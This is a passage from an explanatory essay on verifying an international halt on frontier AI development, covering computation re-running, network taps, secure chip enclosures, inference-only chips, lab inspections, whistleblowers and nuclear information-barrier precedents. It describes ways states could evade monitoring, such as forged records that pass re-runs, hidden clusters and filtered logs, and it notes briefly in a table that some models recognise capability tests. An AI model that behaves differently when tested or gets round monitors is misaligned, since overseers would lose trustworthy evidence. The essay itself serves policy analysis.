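Two of the calculation's four assumptions concern the records. The records must be complete, because inspectors cannot select a job that nobody recorded. The operator must also commit to the records before learning which pieces the inspectors will choose, for example by handing over a digital fingerprint of each one.

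The computations must be repeatable. AI chips round numbers, so the result can change slightly with the order of addition, and an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, which a cheater could exploit. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to construct false records that pass a re-run, and they list tests for such records as an open research problem.

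Each government would also have to be sure that the machine that repeats the work gave correct results and did not leak the other side's models.

Network taps could help check the first assumption, that the records are complete. A tap is a device that copies some of the data passing between chips or servers, so that inspectors can check whether the data fits the declared jobs. Taps between servers are easier to add but don't show what happens inside each server. Capturing all the data passing between chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. If the data is encrypted, the operator must also share the key.

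The first working versions are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot re-running system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's output when repeated runs do not match exactly. Amodo is also working on power analysis, tap design and ways to wipe a machine's memory. The post gives no results, so it doesn't show how well the system catches false records.

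Koopmanschap and Barten find that only three of the eight proposals include re-running. Even a perfect system would only confirm that the operator did what it declared. If the operator honestly declared an experiment meant to make training more efficient, inspectors would still have to decide whether the agreement allowed it.

### Secure enclosures and built-in security

Inspectors could also put a monitoring device next to each chip. In the FlexHEG design, a secure processor sits in a protective housing with the AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors compare with the declared work, and it can control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The device can destroy the chip if someone tries to open the housing. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit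 it to existing chips.

These devices would give much better evidence than a power meter, but someone would have to make and install them at enormous scale. Both governments would also have to check them for hidden functions, because a device that can read a chip's memory or shut it down would be well suited to spying or sabotage.

Many chips already have security features. One is secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Another is Confidential Computing, which lets an agreed program work on encrypted data without revealing the data to the chip's operator. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

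With these features, a chip could produce a signed certificate for each job, identifying the code and data it used, so inspectors would not have to infer the work from outside. Designers could also make chips slow down unless they regularly received a signed permission, so a chip in a hidden data centre would soon become useless. However, most such enforcement methods are still policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*.

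The state under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and may also have designed them, so Baker and colleagues consider today's protections unlikely to withstand it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Security can improve, though. The secure boot on iPhones was easy to get around in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones with old software.

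Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software, but a flaw in the chip itself is usually permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the world's stock of 22 million H100-equivalents would cost about $660 billion. Devices outside the chip avoid much of this expense, so they seem the better choice for existing hardware, while stronger built-in security makes more sense for future chips.

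### Chips that can only run models

If governments are going to replace chips anyway, they could choose new ones that are useless for training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposes a "hardwired pause" based on this idea. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

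The United States and China would stop producing chips that can train frontier models, and factories would make inference-only chips instead. As these became available, the two countries would phase out the old chips. Frontier training might pause for ten years, while people continued to use existing models. Fithian, Holliday and a co-author add in Mint that countries could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would openly declare their work.

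Unlike inference, training requires a chip to calculate how each weight should change and then change it. A chip can make training impractical by restricting the operations needed for it. Chips could also accept only approved models.

The most extreme version builds the weights into the circuits, so nobody can change them. The Canadian company Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but no independent tests had confirmed this. In August 2026 AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, agreed to buy Taalas, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*.

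The HC1 shows that such chips can exist, but its model is tiny by frontier standards. A trillion-weight model would need about 125 chips of the same capacity. Analysts quoted by Network World also doubt that many companies want a chip that becomes obsolete with its model. The hardwired pause proposal has a good answer to this, that models would stay current for much longer if nobody trained new ones.

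A fixed model also creates a safety problem, because if researchers found a dangerous flaw in it, Taalas could modify only the chips still in the factory. The HC1 does accept adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. An operator could use one to correct the flaw, but could also load one trained elsewhere to add a forbidden skill, so inspectors would have to check the adapters too.

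A larger weakness is that inference can make a model more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can reach frontier-level performance if they reason for longer, make repeated attempts or work as agents. For example, if a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of independent attempts, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, and a computer may be able to pick out the correct answer. *Beyond Training* calls this use of extra inference the dominant way of producing capability at the frontier today. That seems too strong, because developers also use post-training to teach models to reason for longer. Still, people can get more out of a model even after its weights are frozen.

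As Holliday notes, AI systems could not improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. But they could still invent better training methods, which someone could test on any remaining chips that could train models.

The old chips would also be around for years while factories switched to the new ones, and inspectors would meanwhile have to rely on the methods for existing chips. Fithian acknowledges that these methods are still in development and will probably take time to become reliable. He is more optimistic about the scale of cheating inspectors would have to catch. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model. The Mint article argues that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

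That makes the pause easier to verify than a ban on all runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the margin is still small. If inspectors tracked 98.5 per cent of the world's chips, the missing 330,000 H100-equivalents would be in the same range as Astra's chip count, although Astra's newer chips probably count for more than one H100 each. The Mint article warns that a pause might not last without a complete enough count of existing chips, and that cheating could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

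### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues do not expect any one method to be perfect, so they propose six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. They also list selected research and engineering problems for the three technical layers, but not for the three that rely on people, partly because the research was unclassified.

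| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Selected unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Identify disguised code, models and data; check that a finished chip matches its design; develop well-tested security hardware and get it into leading chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Establish from this data that a cluster ran only the declared job; make suitable taps; build small computing clusters that both sides can secure |
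| Analog sensors and re-running | Trusted machines repeat samples, and power readings show whether the work adds up | Detect records designed to fool a re-run; predict the speed and power use of an honest job; make suitable sensors and tamper-proof housings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Not listed |
| Interviews | Employees reveal violations through inconsistent answers | Not listed |
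| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, if necessary without the other state's cooperation | Not listed |

Combining methods can make up for the weaknesses of each. If three independent methods each had a 60 per cent chance of revealing a violation, together they would have a 94 per cent chance. But methods are not independent if one trick defeats them all, and a cheater will look for whatever they check least well. If a system monitors declared data centres almost perfectly but has only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, its chance of catching a state that builds a hidden one is still about 20 per cent.

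Baker and colleagues expect a state to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on the problems the paper lists. They recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system to expose its flaws. According to Amodo's post, the start-up Lucid Computing is running a test of this kind on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. The post describes a red team that has government funding, controls the test plan and is supposed to publish its results, including failures, but it gives no results for this project either. If the red team failed to defeat the equipment, that would not prove the equipment could withstand a state with far more money and time.

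The layers that rely on people need little preparation. They also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because anyone who tampers with chips or falsifies records may need help from colleagues who could report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. But as AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people may know enough to report a violation.

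## Checking the research itself

Network taps, power readings and re-running are all ways to check computations, and they work best on large ones. A ban on capability research would also cover work that takes very little computing. A state could obey every limit on training runs while its researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

### Why research is harder to check than training

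Researchers usually try an idea on small models first. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing went into 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer. A quarter used almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, but testing them could still take many chips at once.

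The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models, is on Barnett's list. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed could repeat all of that training in 28 hours.

A server with eight H100s draws about 11 kilowatts including cooling, no more than some home car chargers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers computing on this scale effectively undetectable.

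Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the real work used more computing. But the researchers had little reason to economise, so they could probably manage with less under a ban. Large tests are harder to avoid, because developers report that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in bigger models. A secret team would eventually want more chips to find out which of its ideas were worth using.

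Even inspectors who found a small experiment might not recognise it as forbidden. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so an inspector in 2017 would have seen a project to improve translation software. Similarly, an engineer trying to make a medical model cheaper to train may find a method that works for any model. Power readings can sometimes distinguish training from inference, but Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be harder to enforce with power readings.

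Research results are also easy to move. The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, while a new training method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. People who knew their company's methods before a halt would still know them afterwards, and could take them to another employer or country.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI, contains a draft treaty for a halt. Scher and colleagues would rather not restrict research, but think a limit on computing would fail unless research is restricted too. They cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year.

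That estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This works out at anything from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. It covers only pre-training, and post-training has improved as well, so a combined rate of 6x is conceivable. For a model that needs 10,000 chips today, and a training run of fixed length, the difference soon becomes large:

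| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 5,600 | 3,100 | 1,700 | 11 years |
| 3x | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 | 5.9 years |
| 6x | 1,700 | 280 | 46 | 3.6 years |

The last column matters because MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Half of the improvements on Barnett's list would have needed no more than eight.

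Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. If a secret team made a discovery like that during a halt, the agreement's chip limits would be out of date and the inspectors would not know it. But a small hidden project might not get the full benefit, because some of the most important innovations work differently at small and large scales.

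A ban could greatly slow this progress without stopping it. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to 10 per cent would reduce a gain of 3x a year to about 12 per cent a year, and the 16-chip point would be almost 60 years away. This estimate is probably too hopeful, since the remaining researchers would work on the most promising ideas first. Scher's guess also depends on credible enforcement, and a government running a secret programme would not enforce the ban against itself.

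### The precedent of biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent for a ban of this kind. It forbids states from developing or making biological weapons but allows them to work with the same organisms for peaceful and protective purposes. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine needs much the same skills and equipment as one that grows it for a weapon. The convention has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

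The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose institutes and factories employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the convention gave them no right to send inspectors. They learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

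From 1995, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of its companies and its biological defence programme. The negotiations then collapsed. Governments could raise both objections to inspections of AI research, and both could be right, since a visit may expose much of a company's permitted work without revealing a secret team elsewhere.

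Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still discussing verification. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the US non-profit NTI, describes a working group that has spent almost four years preparing recommendations for a 2027 review conference. The group's seven subjects include compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left. It had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, but states still disagreed strongly about controls on transfers of materials and expertise.

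Inspectors of AI research would have an advantage over inspectors of biological research. A small amount of a biological agent can be dangerous in itself, but a new training method usually matters only when someone trains a model with it. If the training takes thousands of chips, inspectors have another chance to catch the violation. This advantage shrinks as training needs fewer chips.

### What MIRI's draft would ban, and whom it would watch

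MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research into:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to stay under the limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
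- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities. An international technical body would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and could revise those decisions as the field changed. States would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

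This leaves the hardest decisions to the technical body. US officials do a similar job under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private company. They have had decades to work out what the law covers. In an emergency, the technical body would have to rule on thousands of existing projects at once, and researchers could not be sure what was legal until it ruled.

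The number of people an inspectorate would have to watch depends on how broadly it defined the group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have some technical knowledge of AI. An inspectorate could get to know the companies' technical staff, but it could do little more than keep a list of the conference attendees.

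Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The United States and China would interview people who had done the research before it was restricted, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. States might also need to find these people other jobs. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and a halt would put many AI researchers in a similar position.

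If one party suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no state can block an inspection on its own. But their inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would also give the host time to move a few servers.

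A more promising idea is to look for the results of secret research on chips that inspectors already monitor. A covert team could run its experiments on a few hidden servers, but it would want a large cluster to make use of what it found. Scher proposes that anyone training a model on a monitored cluster submit the code for review, probably by software. Any unfamiliar method in the code that mattered for frontier AI would probably have come from forbidden research. The review would not catch a state that had a large hidden cluster. It would also require a list of the methods that companies knew when the halt began, including their trade secrets, because otherwise reviewers could not tell whether a method was new.

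Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms altogether and stresses that some are not ready to use. Several would add evidence about declared organisations:

| Method | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | An AI system screens code and experiment logs and reports only suspected violations | Inspectors must know that it sees all the code and that nobody can fool it |
| Registration of research plans | Organisations submit projects for approval before they start | It is hard to predict what research will lead to |
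| Signed statements | Five or more employees from different divisions certify that no forbidden work is under way | A competent violator could easily get round it |
| Monitoring of inference | Software reads requests to AI models and their answers for signs of AI research | Users can disguise the work or run it on unmonitored chips |
| Capability tests | Outsiders test models for improvements that nothing permitted can explain | Some models recognise tests, and a secret model would not be tested |

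### Whole-lab inspection

Inspectors could instead go into the companies and watch the work. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, call this whole-lab inspection. They work at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and hope to rebut the claim that a slowdown must wait for years of technical research.

American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to offices and data centres. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see. They write that most of the records already exist, because AI companies save logs of their experiments and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search this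 material, then question staff about anything suspicious.

With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that they couldn't check with a power meter. They could start with the jobs using the most compute and find out whether any were capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, track how much compute a company uses to run its own models internally, and make sure only people start training runs. For post-training, they could look at which skills a dataset was meant to teach and measure how much the model improved. Safety training and narrow scientific work could continue.

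Choussat and Khoja think joint inspections need no new technology because states would give up most of the secrecy that the technology would protect. Secure enclosures and tamper-proof network taps are meant to let a state prove what its chips did without revealing its models or code. A state that lets inspectors read the code has less need for these tools. Choussat and Khoja expect joint inspections to sustain a slowdown for years, during which governments could develop better tools.

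One proposed precedent is the work of American and Russian inspectors, who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI inspectors would be reading designs, while the warhead inspectors counted objects under covers and learned almost nothing about how the other side designed its weapons.

METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack is a closer test. Even though OpenAI cooperated, the investigators at first received incomplete records, and the AI agents they relied on to read them often made mistakes. Permanent access would help with the missing records but not with the agents' mistakes. A government that wanted to cheat could also order the company to filter the logs from its own monitoring systems, so inspectors would still have to compare the logs with independent evidence, such as the site's power use and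 the number of chips it holds.

A state could do forbidden research in a laboratory it had not declared. Choussat and Khoja answer that inspectors could find hidden projects by tracing chips from the factory and checking satellite images and electricity data. If a government refused to open a site, its rival could respond with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Their approach works best against large projects, because the errors in any chip count could hide a team that needs eight chips, or even a few hundred. Sabotage would also punish a refusal without showing what was going on inside the site, and it could make the crisis worse.

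Companies and governments will also object that inspectors would take secrets home. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can already steal most of them. Employees change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. They think any company racing ahead would soon lose its advantage this way. They may be right about the present, but an inspector with access to the whole code base could learn how everything fits together, whereas thieves get only fragments. This matters for the halt as well as for profits, because a state with a hidden project could use its inspectors abroad to supply it with the other country's best methods.

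Choussat and Khoja give less attention to the shortage of qualified inspectors, though they suggest that AI agents could do much of the reading. If one inspector can follow the work of 20 researchers, monitoring the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies would take 250 inspectors, or 500 if both governments wanted their own people at every site. The IAEA's Iran Task Force had only 50 staff before the 2015 agreement. Most people who can tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one could also carry out the forbidden one, so governments would be recruiting from the same small group they were trying to watch. A halt would make many of them available, but the other side would have to accept a rival company's former engineers as inspectors.

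### Interviews and whistleblowers

Someone on a secret project may be the only source of evidence that it exists. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert research.

Under MIRI's draft, governments could not punish people who reported a violation in good faith, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from speaking. The protection would extend to contractors, officials, suppliers and family members. People could report anonymously to the international body, and other member states would offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection for informants.

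Paying people to report violations might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see payments for reporting AI violations as bribing citizens to betray their country.

Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is about 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with 100. With 1,000 people, it is almost certain.

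The Soviet biological programme suggests that a real government can do much better at keeping people quiet. Tens of thousands worked in it, many without knowing its purpose, yet it ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik's defection revealed its scale. In Iraq, too, the most important defector came forward four years after inspections began. Someone might speak up sooner about an AI project if they thought it could kill their own family, which is the hope behind MIRI's proposal. But a government would probably choose the least worried people for a secret project.

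Inspectors could interview researchers without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. They could ask each researcher separately what they had worked on since the halt began, then compare the answers with each other and with the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. MIRI's draft would let the researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect researchers from foreign pressure, but few would admit to a secret state project in front of an official from that state.

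Scher also suggests research into lie detection. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff, so a suspicious reading could at most be a reason to look further. Sting operations might expose researchers willing to join a covert project or chip owners willing to rent chips to one. They would be more useful against private groups than against a government that recruits from its own armed forces.

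### Opening the research to everyone

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further than inspection by having the United States and China let each other see all their AI research. They would then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. Roughly speaking, anything that one AI researcher could read, such as training code or experimental results, would be open to everyone. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

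Opening the research to outsiders would make the rules easier to write as well as to enforce. Inspectors with limited access have to know in advance what to ask for, and a company's lawyers may interpret their questions narrowly. METR had this problem when it assessed risks at several AI companies, because it had to tie each question to a particular danger and the companies could redact their answers. If the research were open, outsiders could notice a worrying practice that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at this and would have a strong reason to report a rival that broke the rules.

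MIRI's draft takes almost the opposite approach. States would stop publishing banned research, and Scher recommends keeping existing algorithms and data secret to slow covert projects. The disagreement is partly about which danger is greater. Openness helps catch cheating in declared laboratories, but it also gives any hidden laboratory everyone else's knowledge. Under a complete halt there would be fewer new discoveries to leak, so openness would do less harm than under Plan A, where research continues. But if the halt failed, there would be no way to undo the publication of everything the companies already knew.

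Britain, Russia and the United States tried a much smaller exchange in biology. In 1992 they agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites and, later, military ones. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s without reaching Russia's military laboratories.

China's government might also reject full openness. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favours independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. This is one scholar's view, but many American companies would probably agree.

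### Would research by AI systems be easier to see?

Most of these difficulties arise because research is small in scale and done by people. Inspection may become easier as AI systems take over more of the work. Unlike a scientist, an AI system can think about an algorithm only while a chip is running, and its operator can record every line of code it writes and every experiment it starts. Searching those records would raise far fewer legal and moral objections than reading people's private messages.

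Research has also been using more computing. In Barnett's data, the number of operations behind each improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (excluding improvements that needed almost none), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of about 2.1. If this continued until 2028, a typical improvement would take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, far more than the 16 chips that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities.

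There is a fairly strong argument that inspectors in a declared laboratory might learn more about research done by AI systems than about research done by a human team. The company would have to record all the work of its AI systems, and inspectors would have to be able to check that the records account for every chip. There would be too much for people to read, as METR found after the Hugging Face attack, so other AI systems would have to do much of the reviewing.

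It is much weaker for hidden laboratories, whose records inspectors never see. A thousand H100s would be easy to miss, since they are only 0.3 per cent of the 330,000 that inspectors might fail to track. Barnett's trend also describes what researchers used when chips were plentiful, and he expects scarcity would push them towards smaller experiments and methods that need less computing.

The AIs doing the research might need even less hardware than their experiments. In the earlier example, 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens a second. If each AI wrote 50 tokens a second, those chips could run 2,000 of them at once on about 180 kilowatts. The team's progress would depend on how many experiments it had to run, and Scher notes that existing studies reach different conclusions about how much a shortage of computing would slow it.

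Scher argues that once AI systems can do most of the work, a covert project will need only computing, not scarce human experts. It would then also have few people who could give it away. In its 2025 draft, MIRI's team judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

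## Protecting secrets and trusting the equipment

Inspectors see almost everything in a whole-lab inspection. A government that refused one would need equipment that examines its secrets and reports to inspectors only whether the government is following the rules.

Suppose American inspectors want to put a monitoring device in a Chinese data centre. China must be sure that the device reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer, and the United States must be sure that nobody has altered it to give a false one. These requirements tend to conflict. China cannot tell what the device sends home if American engineers build and seal it, but the United States cannot rely on its reports if China builds it or opens it to check.

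Nuclear scientists faced the same problem when they tried to measure warheads. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues at two American weapons laboratories and a Russian one, calls protecting secrets and trusting the equipment "seemingly contradictory constraints".

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors who watch a country give up nuclear weapons need evidence that a sealed container holds weapon plutonium, not a dummy. Plutonium emits radiation that would identify it, but a full measurement can reveal details of the weapon's design, and opening the weapon would reveal far more. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* concludes that inspectors will therefore always have to accept some uncertainty.

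An information barrier is an instrument that takes the full measurement but shows only yes or no. Detectors inside a closed box measure the container being inspected, a computer in the box compares the readings with agreed limits, and the inspectors see a green or red light.

The most serious attempt to build one was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996 so that the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Some of this material still had the secret shapes of warhead parts. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes in *The Trilateral Initiative* how the experts chose their method. They first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret and so could be used without restriction. They found none, so they settled on information barriers. They also gave up on proving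 that an object was a warhead, since that would have required a trusted reference measurement of a real one.

The instrument they designed was called AVNG, and a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built it. According to *Testing the AVNG*, it answered three questions:

- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is there more than 2 kilograms of it?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons?

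Three such answers reveal very little if the limits stay fixed. If inspectors could change the mass limit and measure again, each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 8 grams. The host therefore has to control how many questions the inspectors ask as well as what the lights show.

Hiding the readings makes the green light harder to trust, because a doctored box could show green for anything. *AVNG authentication features* lists three remedies: inspectors can measure unclassified items with more of the data displayed, study how the system works, and randomize the order of measurements. AVNG had an open mode, which showed all the readings for known, unclassified material, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights and disabled the system if anyone opened it. A cheat could still design a box that worked correctly in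 open mode and gave false results in secure mode, so the inspectors also had to understand the design.

The three parties never settled how to make sure they could trust the equipment. Mayhew (2021) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that if the IAEA had supplied it, the United States and Russia would have tested it by methods they kept to themselves, and the agency would then have had to check that they had not tampered with it. A government that rejected a device might not have said why, or given it back. The working group decided that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but it was still debating how to do this when the project ended.

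By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to agreeing on a model text. But the new Bush and Putin governments were less interested and closed the project in 2002. In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That conclusion was somewhat generous, because the question of equipment was still open. The parties had not agreed on the cost either, although one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year.

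American and Russian scientists kept working on AVNG without the IAEA. *AVNG system demonstration* reports that they showed it to a joint audience in Sarov in June 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium. That was 13 years after the project began. The Trilateral Initiative never took effect, so the IAEA never used AVNG to check material.

Britain and Norway began similar work in 2007, partly to find out how much a country without nuclear weapons could verify. British officials could not show Norwegians a real warhead, so in a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state, using radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon, and the British played the inspectors. The two teams jointly developed an information barrier, keeping it simple so that both could understand every part. They practised managed access in a second exercise, in Britain in 2010. The UK-Norway Initiative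 produced prototypes and gave people experience, but no government has used its equipment to verify real disarmament.

If the boxes were simple and cheap, the host could supply ten, and the inspectors could pick one to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host had altered one box, the inspectors would have only a 10 per cent chance of picking it for use and missing the fraud. If the host had altered two or more, at least one would end up in the inspectors' laboratory. The box that measured the weapon would stay with the host for good, so it could not carry secrets out.

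### A data centre that both governments trust

An information barrier for AI would have to do much more than measure one metal. To re-run a sample of declared work, a computer needs the code, the data and the saved copies of the model, all of which the operator wants to protect. An operator that supplied the computer could rig it to confirm false records, and inspectors who supplied it could use it to steal the model.

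Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties believe is secure enough not to leak the work it re-runs. They call this "a tall order", and no such facility exists. Harack is more hopeful about combining such a data centre with special monitoring hardware in ordinary ones. He thinks this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

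The facility could be small, like the clusters Baker and colleagues propose, because a few trusted servers are enough to re-run samples from a very large site. With only a few dozen servers to check, each government could examine the parts far more closely than it could in an ordinary data centre. The two governments would need convincing evidence on five points.

**The chips match their design.** A processor passes through design firms, factories and packaging plants in several countries, and its memory comes from other companies. Any of these companies could add a hidden function, on its own initiative or on a government's orders. Engineers could take some chips apart, scan the circuits and compare them with the design, but Baker and colleagues list this comparison as a problem that still needs research. Suppose the two governments bought 200 chips and destroyed 100, chosen at random, to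 examine them. If ten of the 200 had been altered, the chance that none of the ten was examined would be less than 0.1 per cent. If only one had been altered, the chance of missing it would be 50 per cent. A flaw in the design itself would be in every chip, but examiners would have to recognise it among the 80 billion transistors of an H100.

**The software is what both sides approved.** This includes firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls each component. Each government could build the program from the same source code on its own computers and check that the results were identical. That works only if suppliers hand over their source code, which many treat as a trade secret.

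**Only the agreed answer should leave the facility.** Computers can leak information through radio emissions, power use and the time they take to reply. The facility would need shielding, its own power supply and a fixed schedule for giving answers. Drives that had held a model would have to stay inside until both sides had watched them being destroyed.

**The work that goes in is genuine.** Before re-running anything, the trusted machines could check the files against the digital fingerprints the operator had already handed over.

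**Nobody changes anything later.** Both governments would need seals, cameras and probably guards at the site day and night.

They would have to trust the building too. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had hidden listening devices throughout the structure, and it did not open a secure building there until 2000. The Trilateral Initiative's experts expected a similar problem at the plants that would have converted warhead material into reactor fuel. They judged that these plants would need designs that all the parties had agreed on.

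*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls chips trusted by rival governments a likely "non-starter", because each government trusts only the chips it makes itself. The post describes a proposal that relies on physical inspection and optical splitters instead. A splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre-optic cable so that two computers receive the same data. It contains no electronics to tamper with.

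Two governments could use this idea for re-running. Each would put its own computer in a sealed room, a splitter would send both machines the same work, and the inspectors would accept a record only if both machines confirmed it. The operator could not then fake a result by rigging its own machine. The inspectors' machine would have access to the secrets but could never leave the room.

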